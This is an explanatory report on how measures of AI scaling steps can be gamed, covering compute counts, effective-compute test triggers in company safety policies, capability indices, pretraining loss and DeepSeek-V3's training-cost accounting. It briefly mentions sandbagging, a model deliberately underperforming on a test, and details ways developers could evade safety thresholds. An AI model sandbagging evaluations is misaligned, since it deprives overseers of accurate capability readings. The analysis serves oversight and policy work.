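# How measures of AI scaling steps can be gamed: compute counts and benchmark scores

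## What a scaling step is and why a developer might understate it

A scaling step is the increase in resources or capabilities from one AI model to a later one. The earlier model is called the baseline model. Developers such as OpenAI, with its GPT models, and Anthropic, with its Claude models, have taken many such steps since 2020. Some people now want to limit the size of each step so that developers and outside evaluators can test one model thoroughly before anyone builds a much stronger one.

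Anthropic's chief executive is among them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He proposed that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third-party evaluators confirm this, but he did not propose a halt. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

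The reasoning behind small steps is older than these proposals. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examined the worry that people will have to get a dangerously powerful AI right on the first try, with no chance to learn from failure. Carlsmith replied that people do sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, such as the moon landing, and that they generally do so by working first in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one. Small steps keep the resemblance close because each model is only a little stronger than the last one tested. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that AI progress has come through many successive versions, which lets researchers iterate. But Carlsmith also raised a weakness in this approach, which is that testers may learn little in low-stakes settings from an AI that is working against them.

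Limiting the size of a scaling step requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers share pretraining loss and agree on common limits based partly on it. Other possible measures are the amount of computation that went into a model and its test scores.

### Measuring what goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage.

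All of this is arithmetic. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For pretraining there is also a rule of thumb that requires no knowledge of the chips:

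training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training needs per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 32,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. According to the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, developers tend to increase parameters and tokens together because models perform best that way. Doubling both quadruples the compute.

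The rule does not apply neatly to reinforcement learning, where the model also generates many attempts at each task. Generating text takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an accurate count for this stage depends on the developer's own records.

Training compute measures what goes into a model and only loosely tracks its ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, while its practical skills change much less predictably. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. A modest step in compute can therefore produce a large step in ability. Better training methods also get more ability out of the same compute, so some early company safety policies used effective compute, which is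 training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor.

### Measuring what comes out

Outcome measures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by more than 42 points and GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4 by less than 4, but the smaller gain is little evidence of the size of that step, because GPT-4 had left hardly any room for improvement.

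Capability indices are meant to avoid this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and Anthropic has its own version. Both use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, points out that the method can place a model on the scale using any subset of the benchmarks. This is convenient, but it means someone has to choose which benchmarks to use.

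Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure between the inputs and the outcomes. To measure it, a developer runs the model on held-out text, which it has not seen in training, and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models on one fixed dataset from OpenAI's own codebase.

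Loss captures improvements in data and method that a FLOP count misses, but it describes the model before post-training, which can change the model a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives GPT-4o a loss of about 0.904 and o3, a later OpenAI model, about 0.902. The two models score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

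### Three ways to make a step look smaller

Every measure of a scaling step compares a new model with a baseline. On an index, the size of the step is the new model's score minus the baseline's. For compute, it is usually a ratio, such as "four times the baseline". A developer can therefore understate a step by lowering the new model's figure, raising the baseline's, or splitting the step into smaller ones.

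Suppose an index really rises from 140 to 150. Ten points is a substantial step, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's index.

| What the developer does | Baseline reading | New reading | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures both accurately | 140 | 150 | 10 |
| Reads the new model 3 points low | 140 | 147 | 7 |
| Reads the old model 2 points high | 142 | 150 | 8 |
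| Does both | 142 | 147 | 5 |
| Divides the step | 140, then 145 | 145, then 150 | 5 and 5 |

Each error would be hard to notice, but together they halve the step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a reading of 153.99, with an error range from 151.54 to 158.38, almost seven points wide. Shading a reading by two or three points would shift it by about as much as ordinary uncertainty does, so an outsider who saw only the final numbers would have trouble telling the two apart.

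When a scaling step is measured as a ratio, the errors multiply. If compute truly rises fourfold, from 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who omits a quarter of the new total and overstates the old total by a quarter reports a rise from 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only a 2.4-fold increase.

An error that changes both models' readings equally does not change the difference between them. If test answers leaked into both models' training data and raised both readings by 3 points, the measured step would still be 10. Measuring the two models differently can distort the step. For example, a developer might vary elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance on a test. Strong elicitation for the old model raises its score and weak elicitation for the new one lowers its score, so the step looks smaller.

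Lowering the new model's reading also makes the next step look larger, because the new model becomes the next baseline. If a developer reports 147 for a model whose accurate reading is 150, and then builds one whose accurate reading is 160, the developer has to explain an apparent step of 13 instead of 10 or lower the next reading as well. Raising the baseline's reading doesn't create this problem.

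Dividing a step is a special case because it isn't always a distortion. Under a limit of 6 points, a developer could serve the limit's purpose by training a model to 145, letting evaluators test it fully, and only then continuing to 150. Dividing the step understates it if the model at 145 was never actually produced, or if nobody tests it before training continues.

### Looking strong and looking small

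Companies that sell AI benefit when their newest models look strong, because customers compare scores. The familiar ways of cheating on benchmarks mostly make models look stronger than they are. For example, contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, usually raises scores.

Safety rules create the opposite incentive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities supports that argument. Under a limit on scaling steps, a low measurement would likewise let a developer continue without waiting for further tests or approval.

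A developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate a scaling step whenever it sells a model whose step also falls under a limit or a promise. Anthropic provides an informal example from 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another LessWrong post, reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not release a model that would "meaningfully advance the frontier", though the company never made this a hard public commitment. Anthropic then advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than its competitors' models, so it had a reason to make the step look large to customers and small to anyone who shared Moskovitz's understanding.

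How the two incentives balance depends on who sees which number. If customers and a regulator read the same public index, a developer that understates its score loses sales. It avoids that loss if the regulator relies on a measure customers ignore, such as a FLOP count, or if the new model stays inside the company and has no customers yet. Accurate disclosure can also help competitors. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives them a clearer picture of where the company stands.

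However, both incentives favor a high score for the baseline model. Inflating a model's score at launch makes the step to that model look larger, which is a disadvantage under a limit on step size. Once that model becomes the baseline, the same inflated score makes the next step look smaller, provided that the next model's score isn't inflated too. So a company that inflated a score for marketing can later benefit under a safety rule, even if nobody planned it.

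Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under a limit on the size of scaling steps, a developer benefits from anything that lowers the measured size, whether or not it makes the model less capable.

### Lies, ambiguous rules and honest choices

Some understatement is plain lying. A developer lies if its logs show 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it reports 2 × 10²⁵. It also lies if it has a model deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging, and presents the score as the model's best.

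Ambiguous rules let a developer understate a scaling step without making a false statement. Heim and Koessler found no standardised method for measuring training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training. A developer that shifts work out of the final run can then report a smaller number that is true by the usual convention. Vague wording about a model's ability also allows understatement. In the comments on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one reader thought it quite possible that Anthropic had an internal definition of "not meaningfully advancing" the frontier that was compatible with the release.

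Some choices that developers make for ordinary reasons also change the measured size of a step. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers the loss per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit, so an honest choice puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. If a developer moved to fewer, longer tokens between two models, perhaps just to make them cheaper to run, the new model's loss per token would rise and its measured step would shrink.

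Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning, a form of post-training, then usually took only about 1% as much. They knew of estimates that improvements after pretraining could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but judged it impractical to count the compute behind them. That was defensible in 2024. A developer that still counts this way can cite their recommendation, but its count leaves out the reinforcement learning that accounts for much of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o.

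It is often hard to tell whether a developer is exploiting a rule or making an honest choice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it may be "genuinely quite unclear" what counts as gaming a limit on loss. One of their examples is a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, which it might do for sound engineering reasons even though its loss might get worse. Developers can also undermine tests without meaning to. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, repeated trial and error against the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. An auditor may never establish the motive, but can still ask for the old and new models to be measured the same way, which removes much of the error whatever its cause.

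## The fourfold effective-compute trigger in early company safety policies

Some AI companies have tied safety tests to the size of scaling steps. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It also promised to test them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and the tools that models use. If a test showed warning signs and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards for a more dangerous model, it would pause training. A developer that underestimated its effective compute would therefore test later, and might pause later.

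OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published triggers of their own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Under Google's looser *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

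### Estimating effective compute

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this through measures of ability, such as loss on a test set. Google relied on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. It estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That agrees with the rule of thumb for pretraining compute, under which a developer who increases parameters and training tokens by the same factor has to increase each by √6, or about 2.45.

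The definitions leave the details open, but a developer could make the estimate in four steps:

1. Train several models of different sizes with the old method, and measure their loss on the same held-out text.
2. Fit a curve that relates loss to compute.
3. Train the new model with the new method and measure its loss on that text.
4. Find the point on the curve where the old method would reach the same loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.

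Dividing effective compute by the compute the developer really used gives the efficiency gain. Suppose, for example, that models trained with the old method follow this curve:

loss = 0.60 + 0.30 × C^(−0.15)

Here C is compute as a multiple of the baseline model's, and 0.60 is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The baseline has C = 1 and a loss of 0.90. The developer then uses a better method and three times the baseline's raw compute to train a new model, which has a loss of 0.829. The old method would need about six times the baseline's compute to reach that loss. The efficiency gain is therefore 6 ÷ 3 = 2, and effective compute has grown sixfold, so Anthropic's rule requires a test.

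If the developer instead estimates the gain at 1.2, the step is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6-fold, which is below the fourfold threshold, so the rule doesn't require a test yet. On the curve, a 3.6-fold step corresponds to a loss of 0.848, so a difference of about 0.02 in measured loss determines whether the test happens. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, small errors in loss become large errors in effective compute.

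| Company | Rise that prompts tests | Accurate estimate: 6-fold | Low estimate: 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | Test | No test |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2-fold | Test | Test |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | Test | No test |

OpenAI's rule prompts a test either way because raw compute alone has tripled. As long as the new method is no worse than the old one, a developer can't use the efficiency estimate to hide a step when raw compute alone exceeds the trigger. Under Anthropic's rule, the estimate matters when raw compute has risen less than fourfold. With a threefold rise, any estimated efficiency gain below about 1.33 times avoids the test.

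### Where judgment enters

A developer has to choose the text on which to measure loss. If it improved its training data mainly by adding better code, the new model's loss would probably fall further on code than on news articles. Measuring loss on news articles would then give a smaller efficiency gain, and therefore a smaller step, than measuring it on code. The measurement would be accurate, and the developer could defend the choice by saying that news is closer to ordinary language.

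The measured gain also depends on the size of the models compared. Training a second full-size model with the old method just for comparison would be very expensive, so a developer is more likely to compare the two methods on small models and assume that the gain is the same at full size. If the new method helps large models more than small ones, the developer will underestimate the step. For example, a twofold gain at full size might be only 1.2-fold in the small models.

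Extending the old method's curve from small models to large ones raises a similar problem, because the result depends on how steep the developer thinks the curve is. With an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.15, the old method in the example would improve faster with compute. It would need just under four times the baseline's compute, instead of six times, to reach a loss of 0.829, so the test would no longer be due. Two competent researchers could disagree by that much if they had only a few small models to fit.

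Post-training is harder to include in estimates of effective compute. Anthropic's definition covered improvements in fine-tuning, but these don't show up in pretraining loss. A developer that estimated effective compute from that loss alone would find almost no step between GPT-4o and o3. It could use benchmark scores instead, but it would then need a curve that predicts those scores from compute, and benchmark scores change less smoothly with compute than loss does.

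### The safety margin and the three-month rule

Anthropic expected some overshoot, so it added a safety margin. It aimed for its tests to give a warning about sixfold in effective compute before a model reached the level of ability that worried it. Even a model that just missed triggering a warning at one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be below that level.

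This margin covers an understatement of growth since the last test by a factor of up to 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The developer in the example understates growth by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. If it continues training until its own estimate reaches fourfold, the true step is about 6.7-fold, and the model may already have passed the level that the test was supposed to warn about. The room for error was probably smaller than 1.5, because Anthropic also intended the margin to let training continue while evaluators ran their tests. Google DeepMind planned a sixfold warning distance and a sixfold test interval, which left no room for an understated step unless its tests gave earlier warning than it had promised.

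The three-month rule is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of effective compute. If effective compute rose smoothly, it would have to grow more than 256-fold a year to rise more than fourfold between quarterly tests. But a single large training run can exceed fourfold within a quarter. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and its effective compute rises evenly from zero to six times the baseline's. It passes fourfold on day 60, when a developer with an accurate estimate would stop to test. A developer with the low estimate would continue until the next quarterly test. If the last one was on day 0, that would be day 90, when the model was finished. The rule limits the delay to a month, but evaluators would have to examine a sixfold step instead of a fourfold one.

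Google DeepMind's version was weaker in this respect because it counted three months "of fine-tuning progress", which leaves the developer to decide how much progress it has made. Anthropic acknowledged that more dangerous models might call for tests after every twofold rise in effective compute, or for a larger margin to allow for better post-training.

There is no evidence that any of the three companies deliberately lowered an estimate to avoid a test, but outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic promised to publish its test results where possible, but not the effective-compute estimates that determined when it tested. OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but these would not necessarily have covered its decisions about when to test.

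### What replaced the triggers

OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025, but the list of key changes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't mention this. The company now tests every frontier model that it plans to release. It also tests AI agents that represent a "substantial increase" in ability, including some used only inside the company, and minor updates and distilled models whose abilities have grown unexpectedly. When it is unclear whether a model needs testing, a group of OpenAI leaders decides.

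OpenAI noted in the same document that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. This is a good reason to distrust a trigger based mainly on pretraining, although OpenAI did not give it as the reason for the change. But the new rule is also easier to game, because a developer can avoid a test by judging that an increase is not substantial, instead of having to produce a low number. OpenAI also presumes in the framework that a model fine-tuned from one below its "High" danger level needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think that the model's abilities have increased significantly. This presumption benefits a developer that takes a large step through post-training and doesn't look closely at the result.

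OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers models that fall under Californian and European law. The company acknowledges that this coverage depends on legal compute thresholds. The tests the framework describes take place before deployment, rather than after a set rise in effective compute.

OpenAI changed its approach again after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a new requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. This rule depends on a model's level of ability, so dividing a step or raising the baseline's score doesn't help a developer avoid it, though underrating the new model still does. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement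 learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would remove the need to measure the step. Someone would still have to decide which runs count as frontier, and a developer could try to describe a new run as a minor extension of one it had already documented.

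Google DeepMind has published three more versions of its framework, the latest in April 2026. According to the Substack article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The 2024 version was also based on these levels, and its sixfold interval was meant to catch a model before it reached one.

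Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, after using it for a year, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. One current threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate.

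This threshold measures how fast models improve, whereas the fourfold trigger measured how much they had improved. A company could therefore take one very large step without meeting it if the step took long enough. A developer could also game it by skewing different numbers. Suppose a company's models gain 20 points on a capability index in a year and would have gained 10 without help from AI. The pace has exactly doubled. If the company puts the second figure at 10.5, the pace has risen only 1.9-fold. Nobody can observe that figure directly, because it describes a hypothetical year without AI's help. The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a developer could attribute more of the gain to extra staff or computing power.

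The result can come very close to the threshold. In a risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section with access to the unredacted report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97-fold, and thought that the public version understated it. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not. Since 1.97 is less than 2, this is not evidence that Anthropic shaded its calculation, but a reader of the public report could not have seen how close the figure was to 2.

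On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A company trying to look slow could easily have justified waiting. But meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop training. Its plans include recording critical development work and testing more thoroughly for misaligned behavior, and it has said it cannot commit to following its stricter recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check whether its forecast is too high or too low.

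## DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost and the choice of what to count

Raw training compute should be easier to measure than effective compute, because it doesn't require estimating how efficient the training method is. But a developer still has to decide which work to count. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually detailed figures that show how much this decision matters. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million and described the model's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars.

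### From GPU-hours to FLOP

DeepSeek calculated V3's reported training cost by multiplying the GPU-hours it used by a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one chip, in this case an Nvidia H800, running for one hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
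| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 price per GPU-hour is an assumption, not what DeepSeek paid. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed prices between $1.50 and $3 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At those prices, the same GPU-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Because the reported cost depends on the price used, dollars are a poor measure of a scaling step. If rental prices halve between two models, a developer can double its GPU-hours without reporting a higher cost.

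Calculating the FLOP total requires the number of parameters and training tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to separate groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The rule of thumb for pretraining compute therefore uses the smaller number:

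1. Each token needs about 6 × 37 billion = 2.22 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
2. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining needed about 2.22 × 10¹¹ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

The GPU-hours provide a check. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At the H800's top speed of roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and they performed about 23% of that. Epoch AI, which made the same calculation, considered this unspectacular but plausible, because chips training a mixture-of-experts model spend a lot of time exchanging data. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

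### Widening the count

DeepSeek stated that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train models with and without a feature to see whether it helps. V3 also learned from the outputs of a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek developed alongside V3. The table below starts with V3's pretraining and adds other work that contributed to V3 or R1.

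| Work | Amount | Compared with V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V3's pretraining | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 100% |
| V3's training on longer texts and post-training | 124,000 GPU-hours | 4.7% |
| R1's training, including data creation | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| Synthetic data for V3 | About 9,000 GPU-hours (estimate) | 0.3% |
| Training of R1's reward models | At most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP (estimate) | 0.01% |
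| Eight test models | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate) | 11% |
| Failed runs and other experiments | Not published | Unknown |

A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the figures for R1. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000.

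Measured in FLOP, R1-Zero's training was much smaller still. It had 10,400 steps, each using 512 attempted answers. Epoch AI estimated an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens and a cost of 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, which includes both generating the answers and learning from them. Together these figures give:

10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

R1-Zero's training took an estimated 0.2% or so of the arithmetic used in V3's pretraining, but 3.8% as many GPU-hours, because chips do far less arithmetic per hour when generating text than in pretraining. Longer answers late in training would raise the arithmetic estimate, but not to 3.8%.

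Before DeepSeek published these details, Epoch AI had made a careful estimate of R1's reinforcement learning compute, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which was about a hundred times too high. Outsiders could calculate V3's pretraining compute from two published numbers, but for R1 Epoch AI had to guess the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work. Its estimate of R1's cost, about $1 million, was only 3.4 times too high because it had also assumed that the chips would run more efficiently than they did.

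Synthetic data is training text generated by a model. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, including some from the internal R1 model and some from an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The table's estimate is based on the assumption that these examples took as much compute each as R1's fine-tuning data, for which DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU-hours to produce about 800,000 examples. The estimate could be too low, because DeepSeek also trained specialized models for areas such as code and mathematics to help produce V3's data. Synthetic data can also account for a much larger share of total compute. Epoch AI reports that generating it for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, though it calls this an extreme case.

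A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one for R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 single answers. Each answer had at most 8,192 tokens, and training made only one pass through the data, so it took very little compute. Generating the answers and scoring new ones during reinforcement learning would add to that compute. DeepSeek gave no separate figure for V3's reward model.

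DeepSeek completed V3's final training run without having to abandon part of it and restart from an earlier saved version. The company did not publish figures for any runs it abandoned beforehand. Before training R1, DeepSeek tried out the training on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it left that trial out of R1's reported cost.

The eight test models are the ablation experiments for which DeepSeek published enough information to calculate FLOP. Four had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The other four had 20.9 billion, and two of these trained on 540 billion tokens and two on 578 billion. DeepSeek used the models to test predicting more than one token at a time and a new way to spread work among the experts. It then adopted both in V3.

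All the known items together add only about a fifth to V3's pretraining, but unpublished experiments could add far more. Denain and Wu estimated the share of companies' research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

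If the $5.576 million was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the company spent between $25 million and $58 million on research and development compute. This is a rough guide, because some of that money would have gone to models other than V3. The OpenAI estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of investor documents and assumed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. Spending also overstates the FLOP used in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between small runs than during a large one.

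### How V3 and R1 depended on each other

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from an R1 model into V3. DeepSeek tested this method on V2.5, where R1's data raised the score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 74.6 to 83.2.

But R1 also depended on V3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and used V3 to judge some of the answers that went into R1's training data.

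"R1" refers to more than one model, so this isn't circular. An internal R1 model produced data for V3, and DeepSeek then used V3 to help make the R1 released in January 2025. The published 147,000 GPU-hours cover only the released R1 and R1-Zero, so the internal model may have used more or less. If the internal model was also built on V3-Base, adding its entire compute to V3's would count V3's pretraining twice and bring the total to about 5.7 million GPU-hours.

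Counting each run only once avoids this problem, but the developer still has to decide which runs belong to which model. Three rules give very different steps from V3 to R1:

| Rule | V3 (GPU-hours) | R1 (GPU-hours) | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the work done for that model | 2,788,000 | 147,000 | 0.05-fold |
| Add V3's compute to R1's | 2,788,000 | 2,935,000 | 1.05-fold |
| Add each model's compute to the other's | 2,935,000 | 2,935,000 | 1-fold |

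The last row assumes that the internal R1 model used as much compute as the published ones. Under all three rules, the step from V3 to R1 looks tiny or even negative. Yet on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 79.8%. The same attribution problem arises whenever someone tries to add a teacher model's compute to its student's, as with Meta's Llama 4.

### The industry's narrower rules

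The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends a narrow count. The Forum represents large AI developers, who would have to follow any such rules. The brief would exclude discarded versions of a model because their information "is not explicitly included in the final model". It would also exclude recomputation (repeating some arithmetic to save memory). It has no rule on synthetic data or reward models.

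Leaving out recomputation makes sense because recomputation doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum also recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its count by switching to a less precise format, such as the 8-bit one DeepSeek used.

Leaving out discarded models is harder to justify. V3 contains no parameters from the eight test models, but DeepSeek learned from them which features to use. Without that knowledge, it might have needed a larger final run to produce an equally capable model. But counting every experiment would include those that taught the developer nothing. It would also give developers a reason to do less small-scale testing before a large run if a higher count brought stricter rules.

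A wider count doesn't necessarily track ability better. Denain and Wu point out that companies trailing the leaders can learn what works from them and skip much of the experimentation. Two companies could then train equally capable models with very different totals.

In an article written jointly with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that the sum of pretraining and post-training compute misses more and more of what makes models capable. But adding up all the compute wouldn't solve the problem, because the same amount can have very different effects. The article gives the example of o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high think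 for longer before answering.

Two of the Forum's other recommendations would be easy to exploit. One allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The Forum's examples are minor parts of a model's arithmetic, but a developer could read the rule broadly and leave a whole stage of training out of the count. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added about 0.2% to V3's FLOP but raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

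The Forum also lets developers count compute either with a formula based on the model's design, which it often prefers because it is more precise, or by multiplying chip time by the chips' top speed. For V3's pretraining, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the chip method gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, about 4.4 times as much. If a developer used the chip method for its baseline model and the formula for the next one, a 4.4-fold increase in compute could look like no increase.

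### When a narrow count makes a step look smaller

A narrow count always lowers a model's total, but it doesn't always make the step between two models look smaller. If the count includes the same share of each model's full compute, the ratio between them stays the same. Otherwise:

full step = apparent step × (share counted for the baseline ÷ share counted for the new model)

In the examples below, the baseline's final run used 1 unit of compute and its excluded work used 3.

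| Change in the excluded work | New final run | New excluded work | Apparent step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as the final run | 4 | 12 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Grows faster | 4 | 28 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| Grows more slowly | 4 | 4 | 4-fold | 2-fold |

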